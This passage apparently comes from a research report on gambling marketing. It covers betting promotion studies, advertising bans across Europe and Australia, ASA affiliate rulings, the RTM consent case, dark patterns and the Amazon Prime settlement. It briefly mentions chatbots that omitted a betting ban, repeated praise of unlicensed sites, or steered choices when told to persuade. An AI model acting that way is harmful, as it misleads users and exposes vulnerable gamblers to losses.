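McGrane and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and found no significant differences between the two channels' matches in length, timing or the gap between the teams' rankings. But the comparison depends on only 48 matches, regardless of how many bettors took part, so a few unusually exciting games on ITV could account for some of the difference. ITV's commercial breaks might also give viewers time to pick up their phones, whatever the adverts are for. If betting companies sent more texts on BBC match days to make up for the missing adverts, the study would understate the effect. The study provides fairly strong evidence of a short-term effect on keen male bettors, but it did not measure harm.

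### Daily surveys and betting accounts

Other studies follow people without changing what they see. *Gambling Marketing Strategies and the Internet*, a systematic review from 2021, describes one that tracked 202 Australian bettors for a week. Emails were associated with stronger intentions to bet, while texts were associated with more money spent. People tend to see a text sooner, which may explain the difference. *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (Hing, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the wider project behind the opt-out experiment, found that betting, spending and harm all rose with each extra direct message.

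Account records don't depend on gamblers' memories. In *Impact of wagering inducements on the gambling behaviors of on-line gamblers*, Balem, Perrot and colleagues matched a year of French account records to surveys of 9,306 people who bet on sports or horses or played poker, and 5,682 people who played lotteries. In weeks when people used an inducement, they generally gambled more and were more likely to show signs of chasing losses. The study counted a person as chasing if they made at least three deposits within 12 hours, each less than an hour after a bet. The link between inducements and risky behaviour was stronger among people with higher scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI).

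Part of this result is true by definition, because a person can only use a free bet by betting. The following week's result is more informative. The association was weaker then but still present, and it faded quickly afterwards. Balem and colleagues took account of how much each person had gambled the week before, which reduces the risk of mistaking people who were already keen to gamble for people persuaded by the offers. But only 1 to 2 per cent of the people they contacted took part, so the sample may be unusual.

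### Advertising and searches for help in the United States

Internet searches for gambling help are another possible sign of harm, but if they were more common in states with more betting adverts, that would not show that the adverts caused anyone to need help. Betting companies have reason to advertise most where betting is growing, and more betting would lead to more searches even if the adverts had no effect. An advert that shows a helpline number might also prompt searches from people who already had a problem.

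The effects of advertising are also hard to separate from those of legalisation. *As sports betting has soared, more people search online for help* (Riddle, 2025) reports that American searches for help with gambling addiction rose about 23 per cent after the Supreme Court opened the way for legal sports betting in 2018. Searches also rose in individual states straight after sports betting opened there, which makes a coincidence less likely. But people in those states got easy access to betting and many more adverts at about the same time. Joe Maloney of the American Gaming Association, an industry group, told Riddle that legal betting brings problems "out in the light" and allows services to reach people. The rise in searches could reflect more harm, more willingness to seek help, or both.

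### Larger doses and people already at risk

A 2025 review by McGrane and colleagues covers 22 studies of sports-related advertising, most of which link it to more betting. The researchers could not calculate an average effect because the studies measured betting in too many different ways. Only four were experiments, and ten relied on people's own impressions of how adverts affected them. The review also cites an earlier one that found some evidence of a dose-response effect, meaning that more marketing goes with more betting. This pattern would generally be expected if marketing causes betting.

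A dose-response pattern is weaker evidence here than in a drug trial, because bettors who open more accounts and bet more often get more messages as a result. The review also includes two surveys of teenagers in which the link between adverts and gambling disappeared once researchers accounted for other differences, and two Australian studies that found less impulsive or rapid betting among people who saw more adverts.

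People with gambling problems are more likely than other gamblers to say that marketing affects them. *The association between gambling marketing and unplanned gambling spend* (2022) combines two British surveys. Almost a third of current gamblers said marketing had led them to spend money they had not planned to, as did almost nine in ten of those with gambling problems. The surveys do not show whether marketing worsened their gambling or whether people who were already struggling found offers harder to resist. Some may also blame adverts for losses they would have had anyway.

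The experimental results are more mixed. In the Irish study, inducements had a larger effect on people with higher problem-gambling scores, although the effect was somewhat weaker among those with the very highest scores. In France, 9 of the 11 most extreme wagers came from at-risk gamblers, but the test for a stronger effect in that group was not significant. The Australian experiment with simulated sports found no difference between risk groups. Bonuses probably affect at-risk bettors more, but it is unclear how much more.

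Researchers also tend to exclude people with gambling problems, the group they worry about most. For ethical reasons, Challet-Bouju and colleagues excluded anyone with a PGSI score of 8 or more, and the World Cup study excluded men who reported a history of gambling problems. Even if marketing raised everyone's betting by the same percentage, heavy bettors would suffer more, because a 10 per cent increase adds £100 to a weekly stake of £1,000 but only £2 to one of £20.

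### Whether adverts only move customers between brands

Betting companies commonly defend their marketing as ordinary competition for customers. On this view, a free bet attracts someone who would otherwise have placed the same bet with a rival, so total betting stays the same and customers may gain from better offers.

The argument is reasonable up to a point, since some advertising money is surely spent on taking customers from competitors. The men in the World Cup study had accounts with six betting companies on average, so changing brands would have been easy. Two studies in the 2025 review also link sponsorship to a greater likelihood of using the sponsor's products.

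Betting adverts probably increase the total amount of betting as well as moving customers between brands. In Australia, people who stopped hearing from every betting company bet less in total, though the exclusions make the size of the drop uncertain. The World Cup study also counted bets with any company, and found more of them around the matches with adverts. In the Irish experiment, far fewer people declined to bet once they saw an offer, and there was no rival company they could have switched from. The three studies have different weaknesses, which makes it hard to explain all their results away.

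It is less clear whether marketing turns people who don't gamble into gamblers, because nearly all these studies recruited people who already bet. In the French sample, 39 per cent said that promotional offers had introduced them to online gambling, but almost all of them had gambled offline before. Some young Australian men interviewed for *The influence of marketing on the sports betting attitudes and consumption behaviours* (2017) had opened accounts planning to use the sign-up bonus and leave, but then kept betting.

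### What might carry over to assistants

None of these studies involved an AI assistant, so any comparison with one is an inference. The features of betting promotions that seem most relevant are how closely they target a person, when they arrive, and whether they reach someone who already feels an urge to bet.

A Norwegian survey, *Relationships Between Exposure to Different Gambling Advertising Types, Advertising Impact*, found that people at different levels of gambling risk reported similar exposure to television and internet adverts, but differed meaningfully in how much direct advertising they received. Betting companies can choose whom to text, so they may be targeting heavy gamblers, or heavy gamblers may have more accounts. An AI assistant could target adverts more precisely than television or texts, because users tell it which team they support, how much they have lost and how they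 feel about it.

Timing seems to matter too. In the World Cup study, the estimated effect was largest when the researchers counted only bets close to the match. In the Australian experiment, both groups bet most at weekends and around big fixtures, and opting out mainly reduced those peaks. These results suggest that messages work best when people already have a reason to bet. A user who asks an assistant about tonight's match has such a reason and gets a reply within seconds.

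Some of the young men interviewed in 2017 said that notifications and offers during big matches fed their urge to bet. People in treatment for gambling seem especially vulnerable to such offers. In *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* (2022), another interview study, they described accepting bonuses without weighing the terms, while some other gamblers checked the terms first. An assistant could help by explaining those terms, or it could present the bonus to someone who has just lost and wants to win the money back.

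An assistant may also seem more independent than a betting company. In an experiment described in the 2025 review, 100 British football bettors saw invented social media posts. They were more likely to back moderately complex bets when the posts came from an affiliate's account than from a betting company's. An assistant's suggestions might have a similar advantage if users see it as a neutral adviser. The book experiment described earlier also showed that a chatbot instructed to persuade could strongly influence a choice.

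An assistant's recommendations may have a smaller effect than text messages, because a text message interrupts people who may not have been thinking about gambling, while most people who ask an assistant for a betting site have probably already decided to bet. For them, a recommendation may mainly change which site they use. The effect on total betting could be larger when the assistant raises the subject itself, for example through a notification before a match. This would be easiest to test on a betting company's own assistant, such as FanDuel's AceAI, because the company could randomly turn off such prompts for some customers and compare customers' losses over the following months.

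## What happened when governments restricted betting promotions

Governments in Europe and Australia have restricted betting adverts and bonuses in several ways since 2018. If these promotions increase betting, restricting them should reduce it, but the results are hard to interpret because most of these countries changed other gambling rules at about the same time and betting companies soon moved their marketing elsewhere. Rules also vary widely between neighbouring countries. The Mental Elf, a health research blog, calls them a patchwork in its coverage of a 2026 comparison of 30 European countries by Marionneau and colleagues.

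| Country | Main restriction | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Nearly all gambling adverts and sponsorship, except for some lotteries | July 2018 |
| Belgium | Most gambling adverts, with later dates for stadiums and football shirts | July 2023 |
| Netherlands | Online gambling adverts on television and radio, in print and in public places | July 2023 |
| Spain | Broadcast adverts outside 1am to 5am, shirt sponsorship and welcome bonuses | November 2020, in stages |
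| Britain | Bonuses with heavy betting conditions, and offers that mix types of gambling | January 2026 |
| Australia | Betting adverts during live sport before 8.30pm | March 2018 |

### Broad bans in Italy and Belgium

Italy's decree banning gambling adverts let existing advertising contracts run for up to a year. Italians staked about €157 billion on all forms of gambling in 2024, up from about €107 billion in 2018, but this does not prove that the ban failed. Much of the growth came from online games, where players stake their winnings repeatedly, and people turned to those games when the pandemic closed betting shops. Gambling might have grown even faster with adverts. The difference cannot be measured because the ban covered the whole country at once, which left no region for comparison.

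Belgium's ban on betting adverts is still incomplete because it let clubs keep stadium adverts until the end of 2024 and some shirt sponsorship until the end of 2027. Belgium also raised the minimum age for betting from 18 to 21 in September 2024. If young Belgians now bet less, the higher age limit may explain the change better than the advertising restrictions do.

### The Dutch ban on untargeted adverts

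The Dutch government banned gambling adverts whose audience companies cannot control. Companies may still advertise online and by direct message if they can show that they target people aged 24 and over. They had to end sports sponsorship by July 2025.

This approach protects teenagers and people with no interest in gambling, who would otherwise see betting adverts on television or at a bus stop. But companies can still send direct messages, and the Australian opt-out experiment suggests that these make existing customers bet more. An advert matched to someone's conversation with an AI assistant would be more like the targeted adverts that Dutch law still allows than the untargeted ones it bans.

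The Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, estimated in 2025 that more than nine in ten online gamblers used licensed sites, but those sites took only about half of the money people lost. Opponents of the advertising ban cite the low share of losses. However, the Netherlands also introduced stricter deposit limits in October 2024 and raised its gambling tax in January 2025, which both gave heavy gamblers a reason to leave licensed sites. The legal online market had opened only in October 2021, so there was no long, stable period before the ban to compare with.

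### Spain's restrictions and the court ruling

Spain has the most useful measurements. *Sports sponsorship, gambling bans, and regulatory compliance*, a systematic review, describes research that compared what happened after Spain's decree restricting betting promotions with a projection, based on official data, of betting without it. After the decree, people opened 263,000 fewer accounts than expected and bet €216 million less. Companies spent €20 million less on advertising, €5.3 million less on sponsorship and €2.6 million less on bonuses.

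This projection assumes that earlier patterns would have continued, which is a weak assumption because the decree took effect during the pandemic, after months in which sport had stopped and betting shops had closed. The decree also made several changes at once, so the figures cannot show whether the bonus ban or the advertising limits had the larger effect.

The decree did not significantly change the behaviour of people who already gambled. One likely reason is that it banned bonuses for new customers but let companies keep offering them to established ones. A rule that mainly reduces new accounts would at first do little to help the few heavy gamblers who supply most of the revenue, though it might reduce their number in ten years.

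In April 2024 Spain's Supreme Court struck down several parts of the decree, including the bans on welcome bonuses and on celebrities in adverts. It ruled that the government had needed clearer authority from parliament to impose them, so the judgment isn't evidence of whether they worked. Researchers can use the reversal as a second test of the bonus ban. If the ban reduced the number of new accounts, that number should have risen faster than the existing trend once companies could offer welcome bonuses again.

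### Britain's limits on bonuses

A wagering requirement is the number of times a customer must stake a bonus before withdrawing any winnings from it. British rules have capped it at ten since 19 January 2026. If a customer gets a £10 bonus to use on a slot that keeps 4 per cent of stakes, completing a requirement of 50 means staking £500 and losing £20 on average, which is the whole bonus and some of the customer's own money. With a requirement of ten, the customer stakes £100 and loses £4 on average.

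The cap on wagering requirements makes bonuses less of a trap, but it also makes them worth more, which could tempt more people to accept them. In the French experiment on bonuses, gamblers wagered more after receiving an offer with no wagering requirement.

The other new rule bans offers that require customers to use more than one type of gambling. A company can no longer make a football bettor play slots to get a free bet. The rule makes sense because customers who bet and play slots tend to lose far more than those who only bet.

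No published study appears to have measured the effect of either rule. Such a study would be difficult because Britain also raised the tax on online casino games from 21 to 40 per cent in April 2026. Companies may have cut their bonuses this year because the higher tax left them less money to spend.

Companies can also reward frequent betting without breaking either rule. *BoyleSports Gibraltar Ltd* (2026), a ruling by the Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces Britain's advertising code, describes an offer that ran before the Cheltenham horse-racing festival. A customer who placed bets of at least £10 on four days in a week earned a £5 free bet. Betting on a fifth or sixth day earned another free bet for the following week, and betting on all seven earned a share of a £10,000 jackpot. The customer did not have to play casino games or restake a bonus, so the new limits don't seem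 to cover this kind of offer, even though it gave people a reason to bet every day.

### Australia's partial limits

Australia restricts gambling adverts during live sport and for a few minutes before and after play. The country's media regulator later found that gambling adverts had decreased in the restricted slots but increased on television and radio overall. In June 2023 a parliamentary committee unanimously recommended phasing out all advertising for online gambling over three years. The federal government has since favoured further partial limits over a full ban. Its latest decisions are too recent to have measured results. The regulator's earlier finding suggests that researchers should count adverts across all channels, including unrestricted ones.

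### How betting companies adapted

Companies have responded to restrictions in similar ways across many countries. *Regulatory Whack-a-mole*, a review that the journal Current Addiction Reports published in September 2026, covers 16 years of marketing restrictions in 13 jurisdictions. It sorts them into six types and finds that companies worked around every one. The review and Pempus (2026), in *Online Gambling Ads a Monster to Regulate, But It Can Be Done*, describe several methods:

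- moving money to channels or formats that the rule does not cover
- advertising under a look-alike brand, such as a sports news site with nearly the same name as the betting company
- promoting bets through websites and other media that the company owns
- using the exemptions that governments grant while a ban is coming into force
- redirecting bonuses from new customers to existing or lapsed ones

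Look-alike brands are easy to find in Italy. Inter Milan's shirts have carried the name Betsson Sport, a sports news site that shares most of its name with a betting company. The shirt reminds fans of the betting company even though the site takes no bets.

English football has seen this kind of adaptation since Premier League clubs voluntarily removed gambling sponsors from the front of their shirts this season. *Premier League shirt ban leaves gambling exposure largely intact* (Gallagher, 2026) reports a count of gambling messages by University of Bristol researchers over the opening weekend. Branding on sleeves and training kit had risen by 362 per cent, and pitchside boards accounted for 72 per cent of the messages during live matches. Gambling marketing was visible for almost a fifth of broadcast time.

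Even so, the researchers estimated that removing betting sponsors from shirt fronts had cut messages during live matches by 10.5 per cent. The 362 per cent rise may have started from a small number. The overall total was lower than in 2024 but about 42 per cent higher than in 2023, so whether it rose or fell depends on the comparison year. The count also covered only seven matches on one weekend. It is better evidence that the voluntary rule had a small effect than that it had none.

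The review shows that companies adapt to restrictions, but a restriction that companies partly avoid may still reduce betting. According to Pempus, the review also found that limits on bonuses and sign-up offers had measurably changed behaviour, and Spain's drop in new accounts is consistent with this.

The review concludes that governments need comprehensive laws that anticipate new kinds of marketing, because companies can move their marketing money to any channel left open. It compares gambling with tobacco and alcohol, where governments spent decades on piecemeal measures before passing broader laws that worked better. Voluntary rules are especially weak because the companies that write them also decide what to leave out.

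Italy and Belgium complicate the review's argument for a complete ban, because both have near-total bans and companies found ways around them too. A fair reply is that those bans had exemptions. But the case for a complete ban then depends heavily on the comparison with tobacco, which is limited because an online casino, unlike a cigarette company, can advertise, take payment and deliver its product on the same phone within a minute. It can also change any of those steps overnight. A complete ban would probably reduce advertising more than the partial ones have, but the evidence from gambling does not show by how much.

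### Who answers for an affiliate

British betting companies need a licence, but the affiliates that send them customers do not. The Gambling Commission holds each licensed company responsible for the third parties it hires, and can fine the company or withdraw its licence if those parties break the rules. This gives companies a reason to check their affiliates' work.

The ASA can act against the affiliate, the betting company or both. *ASA flags rare affiliate breach in Hollywoodbets Ad ruling* (SBC News, 2025) reports that an affiliate placed a Hollywoodbets banner on the website of a virtual football league, where a user registered as under 18 saw it. According to the House of Lords Library, the advertising code forbids companies to aim gambling marketing at under-18s through their choice of media. The ASA found Hollywoodbets in breach although the affiliate had placed the advert. SBC News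 describes this as one of few recent rulings of the kind. That could mean that affiliates mostly follow the rules, or that complainants rarely trace an advert back to the betting company.

In 2020 a House of Lords committee recommended requiring affiliates to get a licence from the Gambling Commission before working with betting companies. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) told a follow-up inquiry that it had the enforcement powers it needed and that the two regulators mainly needed to coordinate well. But the ASA cannot fine advertisers. It can order them to withdraw an advert and can publish its ruling, which is a mild penalty for a small, little-known comparison site.

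Direct licensing would help most where there is no licensed betting company to punish. An affiliate that works only for unlicensed sites, for example, has no British client whose licence is at risk. The same would be true of some companies that deploy AI assistants. A licensed betting company that paid a deployer referral fees would have to answer for what the assistant told people, but no licensed company would be answerable if the deployer took fees from an unlicensed site or recommended casinos without payment.

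### Adverts shown to people trying to stop

On 10 August 2026, someone in Britain searched for "self exclusion bookies" and saw a paid advert for the "Top 15 Betting Sites UK" from Optival, an affiliate that runs a betting comparison site. The ASA upheld a complaint about the advert on 28 October, according to Evans (2026), in *ASA upholds complaint over betting affiliate ad targeting self-exclusion search*. The ASA reasoned that a person who searches for this phrase probably wants to cut down or stop gambling and may well have a problem. *ASA Rules Against Affiliate Ad On Self-Exclusion Search* (2026) adds that the advert broke rule 1.3 of the advertising code, which requires advertisers to act responsibly.

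Optival said that it had not targeted the phrase and that the advertising platform must have matched the advert to it automatically. This is quite plausible, because search advertisers can choose either exact matches, which show the advert only for a particular search, or broader matches, which also show it for searches that the platform's software classes as related. The software may well class "self exclusion bookies" as related to "best bookies", since both are about bookmakers, even though the people searching want opposite things.

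Advertisers try to prevent this with a list of excluded words, but a similar ASA ruling this year shows that such a list may not be enough. An advert by Smart Gravity, a casino affiliate, for casinos with "Mega Bonuses" appeared after a search for "help with gambling", even though the company had excluded terms related to addiction and safer gambling. The company said it had no commercial interest in reaching people looking for support. The ASA acknowledged the list but upheld the complaint because the company had also chosen broad matching, and so had accepted the risk of an inappropriate match.

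In a 2019 case, an advert for the online casino Casumo appeared when someone searched for how to unsubscribe from all gambling. Casumo told the ASA that it had a list of excluded terms but had not anticipated that combination. An exclusion list can contain only phrases someone has thought of, and people describe their troubles in many ways. An advertiser that uses only exact matches avoids most of these mistakes but reaches fewer customers.

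In the Smart Gravity ruling, the ASA gave instructions to the advertiser but not to Microsoft, whose system had apparently matched the advert to the search. This is workable on a search engine, where advertisers receive reports of the searches that triggered their adverts and can correct mistakes. It would work less well in an AI assistant. OpenAI says advertisers in ChatGPT do not see users' chats, so only the deployer could check whether an advert had appeared beside a confession about gambling debts.

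### Consent from a person with a gambling problem

English judges have also had to decide whether someone with a gambling problem can validly agree to betting marketing. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM, was a problem gambler who lost money with Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019 and had overcome the problem by early 2019. The company placed cookies (small files that record online activity) on his devices, processed his personal data and sent him targeted marketing. RTM sued, arguing that this was unlawful and had caused him to gamble and lose more.

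RTM won in the High Court in January 2025. The judge accepted that RTM had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. The judge concluded that his consent was therefore invalid and that everything the company had done with his data was unlawful. The ruling would have put betting companies in a difficult position, because a ticked consent box does not show whether a customer has an addiction.

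The Court of Appeal overturned the decision on 21 April 2026, holding in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* that the test for consent is objective. A company must prove that the person agreed through a statement or other clear action, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what the person was thinking, and the person's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they consented.

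Sky Betting and Gaming and the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, had both accepted that a gambling problem might affect consent if the company knew about it or ought to have known. The Court of Appeal rejected even this, because consent under the legislation depends on what the customer communicated, and the legislation does not mention what the company knew. A betting company whose software has flagged a customer as a likely problem gambler can therefore still rely on that customer's consent under data protection law. Its gambling licence may forbid the marketing anyway, but the court found that gambling regulation had no bearing on the meaning of consent.

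The objective test still protects people against vague or hidden requests for consent. The Court of Appeal discusses an earlier European case about an online lottery that used a pre-ticked box. The European court ruled that leaving the box ticked was not consent. In a British case, people who signed up for a political newsletter received insurance marketing they had not specifically agreed to. By the same reasoning, a person who lets an AI assistant remember their chats has probably not agreed to receive betting offers based on them.

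Consent is also only one of the conditions for using someone's data lawfully. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that some of the court's side remarks may have given claimants another argument. For example, companies must also process data fairly, and a claimant could argue that sending free bets to a customer the company knows is addicted is unfair even if the customer once ticked a consent box.

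The case must return to the High Court, though the Court of Appeal asked both sides which issues they think remain. Neither court has decided whether the marketing increased RTM's losses, because the trial judge postponed the question of compensation. The judgments are therefore a guide to the law on consent, not evidence of how marketing affects gamblers.

### Whether restrictions send bettors to unlicensed sites

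The most common objection to advertising restrictions is that they drive bettors to unlicensed sites, which offer less protection. This objection recently persuaded the British government, at least in part. In September, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) recommended a comprehensive advertising ban, with a transition period and some exemptions, and said that this would shrink the industry. *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026) reports that the government rejected the proposal in November, saying a ban would not target the people most at risk and could make it harder to tell licensed companies from illegal ones.

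Some displacement would not be enough to make a restriction harmful. Suppose a restriction reduces losses at licensed sites by £100, a share d of that money moves to unlicensed sites, and each pound lost there does k times as much harm. The restriction reduces total harm as long as

d × k < 1

When restrictions reduce betting on licensed sites, some of that money may move to unlicensed ones. If unlicensed sites are three times as harmful per pound, and 20 per cent of the money moves to them while the rest is no longer bet, the harm from that money falls by 40 per cent. If half of it moves, the harm rises by 50 per cent. The objection that restrictions push people to more harmful sites therefore depends on how much money moves and how much worse those sites are, and nobody has measured either figure well.

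Estimates of the unlicensed market as a whole vary widely. In 2024 the consultancy Frontier Economics, working for the Betting and Gaming Council, which represents British betting companies, estimated that 1.5 million people in Britain stake up to £4.3 billion a year with illegal companies. If those companies keep 5 per cent of stakes on average, their customers lose about £215 million a year, which is a few per cent of what people lose to licensed online companies. Yield Sec's estimate for the European Union was far higher, at 71 per cent of the online market. The Dutch regulator, which has no product to sell or members to defend, estimates that unlicensed sites take about half of the money, which is still worryingly high.

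A small number of Dutch players account for those losses, which suggests that displacement, where it happens, mostly involves heavy gamblers. Deposit limits and identity checks inconvenience these players most, and some have excluded themselves from licensed gambling. These seem likelier reasons for them to leave the licensed market than a lack of television adverts. A large unlicensed market is a serious problem, but we cannot tell from its size how much of it advertising restrictions created.

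British parliamentarians have mostly found the evidence for displacement to illegal sites unconvincing. According to Harris Hagan, a gambling law firm, one committee thought the evidence linking adverts to harm was much stronger than the evidence that restricting them would send people to the black market. *UK betting advertising under pressure again* (SBC News, April 2026) reported that a group of MPs and peers had accused the Betting and Gaming Council of using outdated research to warn that higher taxes would push customers towards illegal sites. The group said betting companies in other countries had absorbed tax rises and stayed profitable.

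That is a fair reply on tax, but it only partly answers the point about advertising. A higher tax can lead licensed companies to offer worse odds, which gives gamblers a direct reason to look elsewhere. An advertising ban doesn't change the odds, but it makes licensed brands less familiar. Bjoerck (2026), in *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call*, reports that the industry disputes some of the Lords' data and argues that the committee took too little account of the black market. Both sides have little good evidence, partly because unlicensed companies publish no accounts.

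The government's worry about telling licensed and illegal companies apart has some merit, because if only licensed companies may advertise, a familiar name is a rough sign that a site is legal. But sponsorship in British football has already made that sign less reliable. The UK government's *Consultation on banning unlicensed gambling sponsorship* says that foreign betting brands sponsored clubs through TGP Europe, a company with a British licence, mainly to reach viewers abroad. When TGP Europe gave up its licence in May 2025, its partner brands became unlicensed in Britain, and some still had deals with clubs. A fan could then see an unlicensed brand at a match and reasonably assume that it was legal.

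Bjoerck reports that one clause of the Gambling Act 2005 also limits ministers' power to regulate online gambling adverts, and that the government has agreed to look for a way to correct this. Until the law changes, ministers could find it easier to restrict betting adverts on television than in an AI assistant.

Restrictions on betting promotions probably push a minority of heavy gamblers to unlicensed sites, but this effect is too poorly measured to settle the argument about a ban. It does give governments a good reason to combine limits on licensed companies with action against marketing for unlicensed ones. Otherwise, a restriction could reduce adverts for licensed sites while leaving just as many pages that praise unlicensed ones, which chatbots already tend to repeat when gamblers ask where to bet.

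## Dark patterns: experiments, court cases and enforcement

Rules on adverts and bonuses do not cover the design of betting sites. A site can let customers deposit in one tap but make them search for the page where they set a spending limit. Interface designs that steer, deceive or trap users into choices they would not otherwise make are called dark patterns. Researchers have measured how well some of them work, and courts and regulators have begun to penalise companies for using them. An AI assistant can steer people in similar ways through what it writes, which is harder to regulate than the buttons on a site.

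### Dark patterns in betting apps

*Dark patterns in online gambling* (McGarrigle, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 papers and reports, nearly all from Britain and Australia, and classifies the designs they describe.

| Design | Example on betting sites |
|---|---|
| Easy deposits | A deposit box already filled in with more than the minimum |
| Difficult withdrawals | A minimum balance that customers need before they can take money out |
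| Hidden controls | Links to limit-setting tools in small, dark type |
| High defaults | A menu of deposit limits with £5,000 as the first option |
| Urgency | Countdown clocks, and prompts to bet again straight after a bet |
| Obstructed exit | Accounts that customers can close only by contacting support, but can easily reopen |

If a site's minimum withdrawal is £10, a customer with £8 left can abandon the money, add more or bet it, and two of those choices benefit the site.

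Slot game displays can also mislead players. In a near miss, two jackpot symbols stop on the line and the third stops just above it. The spin is an ordinary loss and doesn't help predict the next one, but it looks close to a win. In a loss disguised as a win, the game presents a payout of 40p on a £1 stake as a win. Britain has banned automatic play and losses disguised as wins.

Many of the examples come from *Behavioural Risk Audit of Gambling Operator Platforms* (2022), in which the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, examined ten British gambling sites. In the United States, the National Consumers League, a campaign group, reported in *Inside the Predatory Playbook of Sports Betting Apps* that none of the three betting apps it examined let users opt out of marketing notifications, although all three let them opt out of marketing emails and texts. One app appears to have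 added a notification opt-out after press coverage.

Joe Maloney of the American Gaming Association defended the industry's designs in Scientific American's *How ‘Dark Patterns’ in Sports Betting Apps Keep Users Gambling*. He said customers expect personalised prompts and quick service, and that adding friction to legal apps could send them to illegal ones. That argument may justify quick deposits but not slow withdrawals, which customers presumably dislike. Maloney also pointed to the apps' safety tools, but researchers who study every sports bet placed in New Jersey found that only about 1 to 4 per cent of bettors under 25 use them.

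Audits show that a design exists but don't measure its effect on people. McGarrigle and colleagues found only one field trial, which the Behavioural Insights Team ran with 45,000 British customers. When the team replaced a menu of high deposit limits with an empty box, customers set limits 45 per cent lower. This is good evidence that defaults affect the limits people choose, but weaker evidence about losses, because cutting a limit from £1,000 to £550 makes no difference to someone who deposits £200. McGarrigle and colleagues report that no gambling site had adopted the change.

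Britain also requires online slots to show players how much they have lost and how long they have played. The Gambling Commission extended the rule to all casino games after an assessment found fewer sessions longer than an hour. The Commission had banned automatic play and very fast spins in the same period, so the display may not be the only cause of the drop.

### How much design changes choices

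The best-known experiment on dark patterns, reported in Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2019), offered nearly 2,000 American adults data protection and credit monitoring, free at first and then for a monthly fee. Participants believed they would have to pay, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards.

The control group saw two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline". In the mild version, the buttons were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Declining therefore took more steps, one of which required people to state that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added a confusing final question and several screens about identity theft, each with a timer that delayed the next step.

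The service attracted 11.3 per cent of the control group, 25.8 per cent of those who saw the mild version and 41.9 per cent of those who saw the aggressive one. Raising the monthly price from $2.99 to $8.99 made no significant difference. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version than people with more.

The aggressive version made participants angry but the mild one did not, so a company that cares about its reputation has reason to prefer mild designs. Similarly, the companion apps' most effective reply to a goodbye was also one of the least resented. The rates may not carry over to betting, because people filling in a survey want to finish quickly, which makes extra steps unusually effective, and few of them had come looking for credit monitoring.

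Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were among the most effective designs. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) got a similar result with a browser extension that randomly changed the design of cookie notices as people browsed the web. Hiding the choices behind an extra click increased consent the most, while changing only the colours or layout had smaller effects. An assistant can leave out information as easily as a website can, and in the Texas test, the chatbots usually left out the state's ban on election betting.

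In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues used the privacy settings of a video-streaming site to test sceptics' claim that people who care enough will protect themselves. They told participants to protect their privacy as much as possible, but several common dark patterns still led many of them to give up data. A gambler who has decided to set a strict limit could fail in the same way.

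There is less evidence on warnings. McGarrigle and colleagues describe an experiment in which 240 British participants saw explanations of the persuasive techniques on gambling sites. The explanations made people more aware of the techniques and more resistant to them, but the study did not track real betting. In a survey of 299 Australian bettors, 58 per cent underestimated how much they would have to stake before withdrawing winnings from a bonus bet. Placing the main terms directly below the offer made it less attractive. Telling people what an offer costs may work better than warning them that a company is trying to persuade them.

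### Amazon and the Prime subscription

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) won its largest dark-pattern settlement, from Amazon. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed up millions of people without their consent for Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other benefits, and deliberately made it hard to cancel. Some purchase buttons did not make clear that they also started a subscription, and customers had to get through several pages of offers and options to cancel. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem, according to Fortune (2025).

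The FTC relied on two laws. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) covers online sales in which a company treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. It requires sellers to disclose the main terms before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. ROSCA also lets the FTC seek civil penalties, which it generally can't get for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

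Five days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing details before it disclosed all the terms. The judge concluded that "no reasonable jury" could side with Amazon on this point, Courthouse News reported. The parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), so the jury never decided whether the cancellation process was unlawful.

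Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. The FTC estimated that the conduct had affected 35 million people, so the customers' share averages about $43 each. People who had signed up through one of the disputed pages and hardly used Prime were due automatic refunds of up to $51, and others could apply. Amazon told PBS that it and its executives had always followed the law.

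The required changes appear in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025). Amazon must:

- offer a clear way to decline, instead of a button that rejects free shipping
- mention Prime in the wording of the sign-up button
- show the price and the automatic renewal on the sign-up page
- let people cancel through the same medium they used to join, without difficulty or confusion

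An inspector can check most of these by opening the page.

ROSCA would apply to a betting chatbot with a monthly fee, such as MonsterGPT, but an ordinary betting account is not a subscription. A case over betting notifications would probably rely on section 5, as NCL has proposed. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. A betting company would argue that customers can avoid the injury by turning off notifications or deleting the app. The experiments on motivated users suggest that people often fail to avoid a harm even when they want to.

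### Suits over sportsbook promotions

Gamblers in the United States have begun to sue betting companies over their apps and promotions. The case closest to the theory of biased advice is *Vest v. DraftKings*, which a West Virginia customer filed in federal court in Massachusetts on 30 September 2026. *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026) describes the allegations. Most of them draw on a New York Times investigation based on internal documents and interviews with more than 40 former employees.

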